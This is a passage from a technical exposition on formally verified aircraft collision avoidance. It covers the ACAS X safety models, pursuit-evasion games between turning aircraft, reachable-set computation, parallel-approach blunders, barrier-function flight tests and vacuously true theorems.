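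Letting the intruder control the whole closure rate is a conservative assumption. If the ownship raises the rate by turning or changing speed, the theorem still applies as long as the total stays below *v*_max. The model also allows closure rates that a real intruder could not produce. For example, an intruder flying at 150 knots directly ahead of an ownship flying at 250 knots can produce closure rates only between 100 and 400 knots, but Model 3 also lets it choose zero.

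Model 3 does not account for any benefit from the ownship turning away. This makes little difference for the airliner version of ACAS X, whose advisories are all vertical, but it matters more for ACAS Xu, which can advise turns.

### Range as a single number

Model 3 describes the intruder's horizontal position by a single number, *r*, which falls to zero as the aircraft meet and then becomes negative. If two aircraft pass 300 feet apart, the actual distance between them instead falls to 300 feet and then grows, so the closure rate reverses even though neither pilot has turned round. Taken literally, the ban on reversal would exclude this ordinary encounter.

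Jeannin and colleagues shrink the puck to allow for the passing distance. This solves the problem for aircraft that fly straight, but not for the intruder in Model 3, which may turn.

The earliest-arrival argument avoids this problem. The distance between two aircraft cannot shrink faster than their relative speed, however they turn. If that speed never exceeds *v*_max, they cannot come within 500 feet of each other before *t*₁, and from then on the vertical gap keeps them safe. So the guarantee also holds for the true horizontal distance, although the machine-checked theorem covers only the simplified motion.

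The drawback is that two aircraft no longer count as safe just because they are on course to pass far apart. Two aircraft that fly side by side at the same speed, one nautical mile apart, will never have an NMAC if both hold their course. In Model 3, however, the intruder could be within 500 feet in 3.5 seconds, because the model has no limit on how quickly *k* can change. A real aircraft would first have to turn, which takes time.

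### When the ban on reversal matters

By the same argument, the ban makes no difference to an advisory issued before the aircraft meet, provided the ownship keeps following it. An intruder that backs away and returns cannot arrive earlier than one that comes straight in, and by *t*₁ the ownship is permanently clear. Even an intruder that circles the ownship is harmless as long as its vertical speed stays constant.

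The ban matters once the aircraft have passed, because when *r* is below −500 the model allows only further separation. Every advisory then counts as safe, including one that sends the ownship back to the intruder's altitude. This is reasonable after a fast head-on pass, because the intruder would need a long time to turn round and catch up, if it could at all.

The ban is much less reasonable after a slow pass. Suppose an ownship at 250 knots has overtaken an intruder at 230 knots and is 600 feet ahead. The intruder could start closing the distance again without turning, just by speeding up to 260 knots, although Cleaveland and colleagues describe the ban as meaning that the intruder cannot fully turn around. If the ownship had meanwhile descended to the intruder's altitude, the two could have an NMAC that the theorem does not cover.

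Applying the test to the distance between the aircraft, regardless of which way they are moving, would remove the ban. An intruder that had passed would then still count as a threat. In the climb example, an ownship level with the intruder would need the full 9,400 feet of separation even if the intruder was behind it and flying away. The safe region would shrink, causing even more unnecessary alerts.

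### Turning and climbing at once

Three of the seven models let the intruder manoeuvre vertically (Models 2, 5 and 7), one lets it change the closure rate (Model 3), and the other three allow neither. No theorem covers an intruder that does both, such as one that turns towards the ownship while levelling off from a climb.

A separate theorem for each kind of freedom is not enough. Suppose the aircraft start level at the same altitude, the intruder can accelerate vertically at up to g/4, and *v*_max is 1,600 feet per second. An ownship that starts 9,400 feet away and follows the Model 3 strategy accelerates upwards at g/4. The intruder matches this acceleration, so the vertical gap stays at zero and the extra distance does not help.

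The Model 2 strategy, an acceleration of g/2, handles the intruder's climb but relies on a constant closure rate. At a closure rate of 800 feet per second, a starting distance of 4,950 feet is allowed under Model 2. If the intruder instead closes at 1,600 feet per second, it comes within 500 feet horizontally after 2.8 seconds, when the vertical gap is only about 31 feet.

Combining the acceleration from Model 2 with the distance from Model 3 should solve both problems. With the acceleration that Model 2 requires, the ownship can stay on or above the nominal trajectory whatever the intruder does vertically. The Model 3 safe region guarantees that this trajectory is clear from the earliest arrival onwards, so the closure rate doesn't matter. In the example, an ownship that accelerates at g/2 from 9,400 feet away is 100 feet clear just in time.

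The argument works because, in these models, the vertical accelerations don't affect *r* and the closure rate doesn't affect *h* or *v*. A machine-checked version would have to show that the aircraft remain inside the safe region when the intruder can change both choices at any time, and that each new advisory passes the test for all closure rates up to *v*_max. This proof doesn't look especially hard, and it would fill the most obvious gap in the set of theorems.

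The resulting guarantee would require more distance between the aircraft, though. Raising *c* from g/4 to 3g/8 while *a*_max stays at g/2 would increase the required distance from 9,400 feet to about 11,900. A pilot delay would increase it far more. With *c* at g/4 and a five-second delay in which the ownship stays level, the ownship needs 23.6 seconds to get clear, as it did in the version of this encounter with a constant closure rate. An intruder closing at 1,600 feet per second would cover more than six nautical miles in that time. Jeannin and colleagues give seven nautical miles as the greatest distance in a typical encounter, so little room would be left.

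Another approach is to limit how long the intruder can stay in horizontal conflict. The method of Kouskoulas and colleagues requires the ownship to be vertically clear only during the horizontal conflict intervals. Model 3 in effect has a single interval that begins at *t*₁ and never ends. If the intruder's possible turns and speeds gave that interval a definite end, encounters that are safe because they are short could count as safe again.

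*Envelopes and Waves* provides a formally verified way to calculate such times for two vehicles that each turn independently onto a new course. Their turn rates, final courses and ground speeds are known only to lie within given ranges. Combined with the altitude envelopes of Kouskoulas and colleagues, this calculation could cover an intruder that turns and climbs at the same time. The analyst would still have to choose each aircraft's sequence of vertical manoeuvres in advance, whereas in a joint version of Models 2 and 3 the intruder could improvise.

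## Limits on turning, and the pursuit game between two aircraft

Model 3 lets an intruder change its closure rate instantly, whereas a real aircraft has to turn or change speed first. Older research models the turn itself, giving each aircraft a maximum turn rate and letting it steer freely within that limit. The researcher then works out the unsafe set, which is every starting position from which a hostile intruder could force a collision.

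An aircraft in a level turn at speed *V* and bank angle φ turns at a rate of *g* tan φ / *V* and follows a circle of radius *V*²/(*g* tan φ). The table uses a bank angle of 30 degrees, which is about as steep as airliners normally fly.

| Speed | Turn rate | Turn radius |
|---|---|---|
| 150 knots | 4.2° per second | 3,450 ft |
| 250 knots | 2.5° per second | 9,580 ft |
| 450 knots | 1.4° per second | 31,000 ft (5.1 nautical miles) |

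### The game of two identical cars

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of pursuit games in the 1950s. In one of his problems, one car chases another, and neither can turn on the spot. Merz (1972), in *The game of two identical cars*, solved the case in which both cars have the same speed and minimum turn radius. The pursuer wins if it comes within a fixed distance, called the capture radius, of the evader. Mitchell (2001), in *Games of Two Identical Vehicles*, reworked Merz's solution for aircraft.

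With a capture radius of 500 feet, the pursuer becomes an intruder trying to cause an NMAC with an ownship that holds its altitude and can only turn. Suppose the two airliners are head-on at 250 knots each, and both can turn at 2.5° per second. The ownship turns right. If the intruder turns left at the same rate, their paths mirror each other, and after 90 degrees they are flying side by side. The distance between them has then shrunk by two turn radii, so the intruder succeeds from any starting distance within 19,650 feet.

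The intruder can do slightly better by cutting the corner. For aircraft that start head-on, Mitchell's equations simplify to

*D* = 2*R*/cos δ, where tan δ − δ = *r*/(2*R*).

*D* is the greatest distance from which the intruder can force an NMAC, *R* is the turn radius, *r* is the capture radius, and δ is an angle in radians. The ownship turns through 90 degrees plus δ and the intruder through 90 degrees minus δ. For the airliners, δ is about 24 degrees, so the intruder turns through 66 degrees and then flies straight. It comes within 500 feet of the ownship after 45 seconds, just as their headings align. *D* is about 20,950 feet, so the airliners, which start 21,000 feet apart, are barely outside the unsafe set.

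| What the intruder may do at 250 knots | Distance from which the ownship can stay clear by turning |
|---|---|
| Fly straight | 6,200 ft |
| Turn at up to 2.5° per second | 20,950 ft |
| Turn as sharply as it likes | at most 23,050 ft |

The last row follows from an escape plan in which the ownship turns until it is heading directly away from the intruder's starting point, then holds that course. An intruder with the same speed cannot catch up, however tightly it turns. Most of the extra distance therefore comes from letting the intruder turn at all, and raising its turn limit adds little.

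Climbing is much quicker. At the same closure rate, an ownship that climbs away from a straight-flying intruder needs only about 5,200 feet.

### What equal limits imply

When two aircraft fly in the same direction at the same speed, Mitchell finds that the unsafe set is only the capture circle. An ownship outside the circle can copy every turn the intruder makes, which keeps the two velocities equal and the distance between the aircraft constant.

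Copying works only if the ownship responds at once. An intruder flying at 250 knots that turns towards a parallel ownship moves about 230 feet sideways in five seconds. If the two aircraft began 600 feet apart, they end up well under 500 feet apart. The published games include no pilot delay, and the ownship in them can change its turn at any instant, which it cannot do in Cleaveland and colleagues' models. A set computed for a continuously steering ownship may therefore be too small for a pilot who follows advisories.

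Even so, the game is more realistic than Model 3 for aircraft on parallel courses. In Model 3, an intruder one nautical mile to the side can come within 500 feet in a few seconds. In a model with two horizontal dimensions, an intruder that turns inwards also falls behind. If both aircraft fly at 250 knots and the ownship flies straight, the intruder needs at least 87 seconds to come that close.

A faster intruder removes much of this protection. Exarchos reports in *An Asymmetric Version of the Two Car Pursuit-Evasion Game* that a pursuer can guarantee capture from any starting position only if it is faster and not much less manoeuvrable. An intruder one nautical mile directly behind the ownship and 20 knots faster comes within 500 feet in under three minutes if neither turns. With a faster intruder and no time limit, the unsafe set can include every starting position, so an analyst has to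 decide how long the chase may last.

### The equations of the game

Tomlin, Pappas and Sastry, in *Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Management*, describe the intruder's motion as the ownship's crew would see it. Let *x* be the distance of the intruder ahead of the ownship, *y* its distance to the left, and ψ its heading relative to the ownship's. If *v*_o and *v*_i are the two speeds and ω_o and ω_i the two turn rates, with left turns positive, then

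*x*′ = −*v*_o + *v*_i cos ψ + ω_o *y*

*y*′ = *v*_i sin ψ − ω_o *x*

ψ′ = ω_i − ω_o.

The terms with ω_o appear because the whole view rotates when the ownship turns.

The next step is to find how close the intruder can get. Let *J*(*x*, *y*, ψ, *T*) be the closest the aircraft come within *T* seconds, minus the capture radius *r*, when the ownship steers to make this number large and the intruder steers to make it small. If *J* is negative, the intruder can force a capture within that time. At *T* = 0 nobody has moved, so *J* = √(*x*² + *y*²) − *r*. For longer times, *J* satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation,

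∂*J*/∂*T* = min{0, *H*},

*H* = max over ω_o of min over ω_i of (*x*′ ∂*J*/∂*x* + *y*′ ∂*J*/∂*y* + ψ′ ∂*J*/∂ψ).

The expression in brackets is the rate at which *J* changes as the aircraft move. A computer starts from the capture circle and applies the equation in small time steps. At each step, it marks as unsafe the states from which the intruder can reach those already marked.

The zero in the first line ensures that a state marked unsafe stays unsafe. Without the zero, an intruder that flew through the circle and out again before time *T* would count as harmless. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proves that the zero has the same effect as letting the intruder freeze the motion at any time. Platzer recommends the same precaution for hybrid games.

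In *H*, each turn rate is multiplied by a single factor, so a player's best choice is nearly always a full left or full right turn. When that factor is zero, flying straight may be best, as it is for the intruder at the end of the head-on chase. Merz uses the term "universal surface" for a set of such states where many of the pursuer's best paths merge. The evader has a dispersal surface, where two choices are equally good. A head-on encounter lies on it because the ownship does equally well by turning left or right.

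In the game Mitchell and colleagues analyze, the pursuer knows the evader's current turn rate but not its future ones. According to CMU Intent Lab, this can give the pursuer a small advantage, but only in games where the players' choices interact in the equations. In this game the two turn rates appear in separate terms, so the pursuer gains no advantage from choosing second.

### A computed unsafe set, and a test on real traffic

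Mitchell's aircraft example sets both the capture radius and the turn radius to 5. If the unit is the nautical mile, the capture radius equals the separation that controllers maintain between aircraft at cruise, and the turn radius is roughly that of a jet at 450 knots in a 30-degree bank. The head-on formula then gives an unsafe set extending 17.8 nautical miles ahead of the ownship, a distance two such jets would close in 71 seconds.

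Exact solutions exist for identical aircraft, which makes the game a good test for software. Mitchell and colleagues compared their computed boundary with about 240,000 exact points. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3% of a cell. However, the errors can go in either direction, so a state just outside the computed set may be unsafe, whereas a machine-checked proof has no such margin of error.

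Mitchell and colleagues also summarise a test on about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada. They played the game twice for each pair of aircraft, once with each as the pursuer, and reported a conflict if either was inside the other's unsafe set. One such conflict was between a flight from Philadelphia approaching San Francisco and a flight from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller resolved it by telling the first to descend. The method caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Kuchar and Yang's warning that worst-case methods alert too often therefore seems to matter less at cruise, where controllers already keep aircraft far apart. The test provides little evidence about aircraft close enough to need a collision avoidance system.

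In another example from the same paper by Tomlin and colleagues, the headings are fixed and the aircraft can only change speed. The ownship can fly at 2 to 4 units and the intruder at 1 to 5, with a protected radius of 5. (They scaled the numbers to make the drawings clear.) If both aircraft fly in the same direction and the intruder is ahead, the ownship slows to 2 but the intruder can slow to 1. If the intruder is behind, the ownship accelerates to 4 but the intruder can reach 5. Either way, the gap shrinks by one unit of distance per unit of time, so the unsafe set becomes a strip that keeps growing forwards and backwards. If the intruder's speed range were no wider than the ownship's, the set would again be just the protected circle.

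Tomlin and colleagues then use sets of this kind to check a manoeuvre in which both aircraft turn 45 degrees at the same moment, fly on, and later turn back. Only the other aircraft's speed is uncertain, because it makes the agreed turns. The ownship may fly freely outside the unsafe set, but at the boundary it must take the one action that keeps it out.

### Why the method stops at a few variables

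The two-aircraft game needs three variables, *x*, *y* and ψ. With 100 grid points for each, the computer has to store a million values of *J*. Adding the difference in altitude and both vertical speeds would make six variables and a trillion values, which would take up about eight terabytes. If the aircraft could also accelerate horizontally, their two speeds would become variables too, and the number of values would increase by another factor of 10,000.

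Mitchell and colleagues could compute games with up to three variables interactively, and games with four or five variables slowly, on a computer with enough memory. They suggest splitting a larger problem into several smaller ones. Any error from the split makes the unsafe set too large, so the result remains safe but may cause unnecessary alerts.

The proofs about ACAS X avoid this difficulty by using formulas instead of a grid. Their safe regions hold for every value of *a*_max, *c* and *v*_max that meets the conditions, whereas a grid computation must be rerun whenever a limit changes. But the grid method finds the unsafe set automatically, while the logician has to guess a suitable safe region before proving anything about it. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, proposes the two-vehicle game as a benchmark for verification tools.

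### A wrong turn beside a parallel runway

Two aircraft landing on closely spaced parallel runways deliberately fly side by side, and one may turn by mistake into the other's path. Controllers and engineers call this a blunder. Suppose both fly at 150 knots towards runways 750 feet apart, and the intruder turns 30 degrees towards the ownship at 2.7° per second. After about 6.5 seconds, it has moved 250 feet sideways and is 500 feet from the ownship's path. If the runways were 2,500 feet apart, it would take about 21 seconds to come that close.

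In *Computing Provably Safe Aircraft to Aircraft Spacing for Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches*, Teo and Tomlin fix the ownship's escape manoeuvre and let the intruder make any blunder within its limits. They then find every position from which some such blunder would bring the aircraft within 500 feet of each other. The escape is a climbing turn of 45 degrees, but their calculation ignores the climb.

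In one case the ownship flies at 150 knots and turns at 4.2° per second after a delay of 2.6 seconds, which allows for the time an aircraft takes to bank. The intruder can fly at 130 to 170 knots and turn at up to 4.2° per second in either direction. From some positions, its most dangerous path turns away from the ownship and then back towards it. An analyst who tested only direct turns towards the ownship would miss these paths.

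The ownship's escape manoeuvre is fixed in advance and guaranteed to be safe against every intruder path, so its pilot knows what to fly and doesn't have to react to the intruder once the escape has begun. This guarantee lasts only until the end of the 45-degree turn. Teo and Tomlin assume that the ownship is safe after that, and find that a longer guaranteed turn requires more spacing.

The same study also calculates how far one aircraft must fly ahead of the other so that an escape is always possible. For two light aircraft, it assumes that the intruder flies at 95 to 105 knots and turns at up to 10.9° per second. The ownship turns at 8.9° per second after a two-second pilot delay and another 2.5 seconds to bank. With runways 750 feet apart and a conventional cockpit display, the required spacing is about 1,500 feet. With runways 2,500 feet apart, no spacing is needed.

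The required spacing grows with both the intruder's permitted speed variation and its maximum turn rate, but turn rate has the larger effect. Raising the permitted speed variation from zero to 10 knots either way adds at most about 150 feet. Varying the maximum turn rate between about 3 and 18° per second changes the spacing by many hundreds of feet. An engineer unsure about both limits would do better to study how sharply blundering aircraft turn than how much their speed varies.

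Teo and Tomlin tested the method in simulation with a model of a Boeing 747, runways 750 feet apart and a spacing of 1,191 feet. They ran each of eight scripted approaches twice, once with the ownship in front and once with it behind. The scripts included turns of 30 and 15 degrees, a steady 5-degree bank, and an aircraft that drifted away and then overcorrected. The two aircraft never came within 500 feet of each other. These sixteen simulations cannot prove the general claim, but they check that the simple equations behind it also work for a more realistic aircraft. Those equations let the intruder change its speed and turn rate instantly, so the required spacing is larger than it would need to be for a real intruder.

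### Turns in machine-checked proofs

In *Hybrid Theorem Proving of Aerospace Systems*, Ghorbal, Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, the predecessor of KeYmaera X, to prove that two turning aircraft stay separated. The ownship can change its turn rate at any time, but a monitor rejects any new rate that fails a safety test. The intruder's speed and turn rate are constant and known to the ownship.

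The test relies on a quantity that doesn't change while both aircraft hold their turns. With *x*, *y* and ψ as before, it is

*I* = −ω_o ω_i (*x*² + *y*²) + 2*v*_i ω_o *x* sin ψ + 2(*v*_o ω_i − *v*_i ω_o cos ψ) *y* + 2*v*_o *v*_i cos ψ.

If *p* is the required separation, the aircraft are safe whenever

|*I*| > 2*v*_o *v*_i + 2*p*(*v*_i|ω_o| + *v*_o|ω_i|) + *p*²|ω_o ω_i|.

When both aircraft are turning, each flies round a circle with a fixed centre, and *I* depends on the distance between the two centres. The condition holds if this distance is greater than the sum of the two turn radii and *p*, because the circles are then more than *p* apart. It also holds if one circle lies well inside the other.

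For the two airliners, each circle has a radius of 9,580 feet, so the centres must be more than 19,650 feet apart, the same distance from which the mirroring intruder could force an NMAC. But here the ownship knows which way the intruder is turning and can choose its own turn to avoid it. If both turn left, they curve away from each other, and the test accepts a starting distance of about 4,400 feet, whereas an intruder that is free to change direction requires nearly five times as much.

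An intruder that must hold its turn threatens less airspace at a higher turn rate, because it flies in a smaller circle. In the pursuit game, a higher limit on turn rate instead gives the intruder more paths to choose from. A proof that assumes a constant turn therefore does not cover an intruder that turns more gently or stops turning partway round the circle.

The proof took 240 steps, about 200 of which needed human guidance, and the program checked it in under a minute. Ghorbal and colleagues derive the test from inexact inequalities, so it also rejects some safe turns. If it rejects every turn, they suggest that all the aircraft search together for a safe combination, which requires communication and pilots who comply without delay.

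Other verified turns depend on both aircraft cooperating from the start. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a project page about verified flight manoeuvres, describes roundabouts in which aircraft on conflicting courses circle a common point and then continue. Analysis with the verification tool showed that an older version, with a fixed roundabout, can fail. Platzer and Clarke (2009) proved that a version with flyable curves keeps the aircraft apart when both enter at compatible times and follow the same procedure. The theorem does not cover an intruder that flies straight across the circle.

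Loos, Renshaw and Platzer (2013) extended this approach to any number of aircraft. In their system, the controllers prevent a collision even if a new aircraft approaches a manoeuvre already under way without knowing about it. The aircraft therefore do not all need to know the whole plan, but each must still run a verified controller.

The method in *Envelopes and Waves* makes weaker assumptions about the intruder, which doesn't have to cooperate or hold one exact turn rate. The intruder must still complete a turn onto a new course, so it is more restricted than the pursuer in Merz's game, which can reverse its turn at any moment.

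### Barrier functions and the F-16 flights

A control barrier function avoids the need for a grid. It is a formula *h* that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set, chosen so that some available control action can always keep it from becoming negative. An onboard computer evaluates *h* during flight and intervenes when *h* gets close to zero.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of such a system on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter. The aircraft model has eight variables, so a grid with 100 points per variable would need ten quadrillion values. Instead of using a grid, the computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. If the predicted path stays within all the limits and completes the turn, the present state is safe. The smallest margin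 along that path serves as *h*.

The system then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command. The share given to the backup is

λ = e^(−β*h*),

where β is a positive constant that sets how early the system steps in. Far from any limit, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. At the limit it is 1, and the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre.

During five flights in September 2024, a test pilot tried to break altitude limits, leave a permitted area, and pull more than 4 g. The system passed all fourteen tests. It kept the aircraft within the altitude and area limits, but the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model's.

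The adversary in these tests was the ownship's pilot. No other aircraft took part, so the flights provide no evidence about how well the method handles an intruder. Singletary and colleagues list avoiding nearby aircraft as future work, and suggest using an evasive backup manoeuvre and adding the distance between the aircraft to the safety formula.

That extension would need a limit on how the intruder can maneuver. The boundary of a permitted area is fixed, so the computer can tell whether the backup will work by predicting only the ownship's path. With another aircraft nearby, it must also predict the intruder's path. For the head-on airliners, a turn that is safe from 6,200 feet if the intruder flies straight may need to begin at 20,950 feet if the intruder can turn as sharply as the ownship.

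## Advice that is corrected later, and proofs that hold emptily

In Models 1 to 3, an advisory passes the test only if a pilot could follow it forever without an NMAC, but no pilot does that, because ACAS X often strengthens a mild first advisory later. Models 4 to 7 of Cleaveland and colleagues let the system correct its advice this way. This makes the theorems more useful, but they can also be true in new ways that don't protect anyone.

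The older rule is too strict, as the example of the two level airliners 25 seconds from meeting shows. "Do Not Descend" fails the test because a pilot who obeys may stay level, so the system has to order a climb or a descent at once. It would have to do so even if the aircraft were 50 miles apart, because Models 1 to 3 assume that a permanently safe advisory is in force from the start.

Cleaveland and colleagues accept that early, forceful alerts are safe in themselves, but warn that pilots who receive too many may start to ignore them. Jeannin and colleagues had developed their test for safeable advisories in response to a similar complaint from the engineers who design ACAS X.

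### Safe for now, correctable later

To express "safe already, or still correctable" as a formula, we choose a time ε after which the system must issue an advisory again. Following the first advisory must not lead to an NMAC before ε, and at ε some follow-up advisory must be safe forever. An advisory that meets both requirements is safeable. One that meets only the first has bounded-time safety.

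The next table shows the results of these tests for the airliners, with ε set to five seconds. The ownship stays level under "Do Not Descend", which ACAS X renews every five seconds, and its pilot responds immediately to a climb advisory by accelerating at g/4.

| Time since the first advisory | Distance apart | Is "Do Not Descend" safe for 5 more seconds? | Can a climb advisory after those 5 seconds still prevent an NMAC? | Is an immediate climb at 1,500 ft/min safe forever? |
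|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21,000 ft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 s | 12,560 ft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 s | 8,340 ft | Yes | No | Yes |
| 20 s | 4,120 ft | No | No | No |

"Do Not Descend" is therefore safeable for the first ten seconds. At 15 seconds it still has bounded-time safety but is no longer safeable, and ACAS X must tell the pilot to climb. The safe-forever rule would have required that climb 15 seconds earlier.

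The table leaves out pilot delay, as do all seven models. Jeannin and colleagues include it when they check the ACAS X table. In their slowest case, the pilot begins to follow the first advisory after five seconds and the next one after seven.

### Bounding the ownship from both sides

The airliners needed only a stronger advisory in the same direction. Sometimes the system has to reverse its advice, for example from a climb to a descent. The outcome then depends on how high the ownship may have climbed before the reversal, and the older models set no upper limit on that height.

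Models 4 to 7 therefore add a maximum acceleration, *a*_up (typically g/2), and a maximum climb rate, *v*_up (typically 10,000 ft/min). The highest path the ownship can follow accelerates at *a*_up until it reaches *v*_up and then holds that rate. If the ownship is already climbing faster than *v*_up, its pilot in the models holds the current rate, since nobody would slow down in response to a climb advisory.

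Every complying flight lies between this highest path and the nominal trajectory, which is the lowest. If *z*_lo(*t*) and *z*_up(*t*) are the heights gained on the two paths, the two-sided safe region for a climb advisory consists of the states in which at least one of these conditions holds for every *t* from 0 to ε:

|*r* − *kt*| > 500 or *h* < *z*_lo(*t*) − 100

|*r* − *kt*| > 500 or *h* > *z*_up(*t*) + 100.

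Whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the intruder must be either well below every path the ownship might take or well above all of them.

Suppose the intruder was descending towards the ownship's altitude, so ACAS X advised the ownship to climb and pass over it. At that moment the intruder levels off, still 1,000 feet above the ownship and 25 seconds away. A pilot who climbs at the minimum rate of 1,500 ft/min will pass about 400 feet beneath the intruder. One who climbs at 2,500 ft/min will come within 100 feet of it, so the advisory is not safe forever. Strengthening the advisory to 2,500 ft/min doesn't help, because an ownship that has been climbing at the minimum rate still cannot get above the intruder in time.

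Reversing the climb advisory to a descent avoids the collision. In the first five seconds, the ownship can gain at most 201 feet and reach a climb rate of about 4,800 ft/min. If ACAS X then advises a descent and the pilot accelerates downwards at g/4, the ownship keeps rising for ten seconds, peaks about 600 feet above its starting altitude, and passes nearly 600 feet beneath the intruder. On any lower path, it passes further beneath. The climb advisory is therefore safeable, even though it points the ownship at the intruder.

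If ε were ten seconds, the climb would fail the test. On its highest path, the ownship would be climbing so fast after ten seconds that it would pass the intruder's altitude before it could descend. On its lowest path, it would still be too low to pass above the intruder. Once the pilot's path was known, ACAS X might well give good advice, such as a descent from the lowest path or a further climb from the highest. But the test considers only one follow-up direction, chosen in advance, so Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that it rejects some advisories that ACAS X could correct.

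The published formula is also too permissive, because it requires a follow-up advisory with some target climb rate but sets no maximum for that rate. In the ten-second example, a follow-up advisory to climb at about 4,300 ft/min would carry the ownship safely over the intruder, so the formula would accept the first advisory. ACAS X cannot issue such a follow-up, since its strongest advisory is 2,500 ft/min. Anyone using the theorem should restrict the follow-up to advisories that the system can issue.

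Jeannin and colleagues used the real advisories when they applied their version of the test to the ACAS X table. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one counterexample, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet vertically, and the table advises the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 ft/min. By the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory, neither a 2,500 ft/min descent nor a climb is certain to prevent an NMAC. A first advisory of "Do Not Descend" would have been safeable.

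### Models 4 to 7

| | Intruder flies straight | Intruder climbs and descends |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory must be safe until ε | Model 4 | Model 5 |
| Advisory must be safeable | Model 6 | Model 7 |

All four models keep the closure rate constant. In Model 1, the system can always leave the old advisory in place without testing it again. Model 4 adds a clock to Model 1, and when the clock reaches ε, the flight cannot continue without a new advisory, which has to pass the test even if it repeats the old one.

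Models 4 to 7 also let the ownship choose a new acceleration whenever its climb rate reaches the edge of the advised range, whereas in Models 1 to 3 it must keep the same acceleration until the next advisory. The change prevents its climb rate from exceeding *v*_up simply because the ownship was still accelerating towards the advised rate.

Model 5 frees the intruder to accelerate vertically. As in Model 2, all the speeds in the test are relative, so the ownship has to keep its relative acceleration *a*_o − *a*_i between *a*_lo and *a*_up without knowing *a*_i. If the intruder climbs as hard as it can, the ownship needs

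*a*_o ≥ *a*_lo + *c*

to stay above the lowest path. If the intruder instead descends as hard as it can, the ownship needs

*a*_o ≤ *a*_up − *c*

to stay below the highest one. A single acceleration can satisfy both conditions only if *a*_lo + *c* is no greater than *a*_up − *c*. Model 7 requires slightly more than this:

*a*_up > *a*_lo + 2*c*.

Model 2 needed to allow for *c* only once, because only an intruder moving in the ownship's direction could be dangerous. With a two-sided region, an intruder moving the other way is also dangerous, because it widens the gap too quickly and could leave the ownship past the height from which a reversal would work.

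With the usual values of g/2 for *a*_up and g/4 for *a*_lo, *c* must be less than g/8, compared with g/4 in Model 2. An intruder accelerating at g/8 takes 6.2 seconds to go from level flight to a climb of 1,500 ft/min, twice as long as at g/4. If *a*_lo is g/3, as for a strengthened advisory, *c* must be less than g/12.

An analyst who wants to cover a more agile intruder can raise *a*_up instead. Because *a*_up limits the relative acceleration, it can exceed what the ownship can produce alone. With *a*_up at 3g/4, *c* can again be almost g/4, but the ownship's highest path then rises much faster. In the reversal example, that path would peak at about 1,200 feet, above the intruder, and the climb advisory would no longer be safeable.

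In Models 5 and 7, the ownship follows a similar strategy. It accelerates at *a*_lo + *c* while its relative climb rate is below the advised range, stops accelerating when the rate is within the range, and accelerates downwards at *c* when the rate is above it. Cleaveland and colleagues note that no choice of acceleration keeps the relative rate constant, because the intruder can change its acceleration at any time. The ownship therefore depends on a warning each time the rate is about to leave the range. In a real cockpit, an automatic system would probably have to do this, since a pilot following a displayed climb rate cannot see the relative one.

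### Estimating the intruder's limit

Models 5 and 7 both include *c*_o, the ownship's estimate of how hard the intruder will accelerate. The intruder must pick an acceleration between −*c*_o and *c*_o.

Cleaveland and colleagues suggest four ways to use the estimate: set it to the worst-case value *c*, revise a low estimate during the encounter, agree on a limit with the intruder, or announce one. Only the first works against an intruder that neither communicates nor gives the ownship time to notice what it is doing.

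In the published formula, the ownship may choose any estimate from zero upwards. If it chooses zero, the intruder must choose an acceleration that is both greater and less than zero. No such number exists, so even an intruder in level flight fails the test. It then loses at once, because Platzer counts a strategy as winning if it leaves the opponent without a legal move.

The intruder can avoid losing in this way only by ending the game before either aircraft moves, but then no NMAC has occurred and the ownship still wins. An ownship that always chooses zero therefore wins Models 5 and 7 from any starting position that is not already an NMAC. Because this strategy needs neither a safe region nor a climb, the formula would be true even if every advisory were useless.

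The ownship is meant to revise an estimate that proves too low, but the formula doesn't require the new estimate to be higher, so the ownship can choose zero again.

The published proof sets *c*_o equal to *c*, and its strategy handles every acceleration below that limit, so it does not rely on this gap. The physical argument is therefore sound, provided the inequalities hold. The printed assumptions of Model 7 include these inequalities, but those of Model 5 omit them. The guarantee, however, comes from the particular strategy in the proof, so a reader could not infer it from the truth of the formula alone.

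Requiring *c*_o to be at least *c* would close the gap, because the ownship could then no longer exclude an acceleration that the real intruder can produce. It would also rule out the less cautious estimates that motivated the feature. To keep them, the model would have to let the intruder exceed the estimate, up to *c*, and show that the ownship can still recover. The published proof does not include this harder theorem.

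### How a theorem can be vacuous

A statement is vacuously true if it holds only because no case satisfies its assumptions. For example, "Every airliner that has landed on the Moon had a working transponder" is vacuously true because no airliner has landed there. Setting *c*_o = 0 makes the theorem vacuously true, because no intruder then satisfies its assumptions.

The bounded-time models can be vacuous for another reason. The intruder's side chooses the advisory and must choose one that passes the test. If none passes, the ownship wins, although in reality the aircraft fly on. The two airliners reach this point 20 seconds after the first advisory. "Do Not Descend" passed the bounded-time test at 0, 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and the ownship has stayed level throughout. At 20 seconds, the aircraft are a little over four seconds from coming within 500 feet horizontally, and no advisory can open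 a vertical gap of 100 feet in that time. Model 4 ends there, and its theorem still holds even though the aircraft are about to have an NMAC.

Cleaveland and colleagues warn that the model "would be vacuously true" if no safe advisory exists, and they draw no conclusions about safety after ε. Similarly, Jeannin and colleagues call it inherently unsafe to fly by bounded-time safety alone, and they use bounded-time safety only as a step towards safeability.

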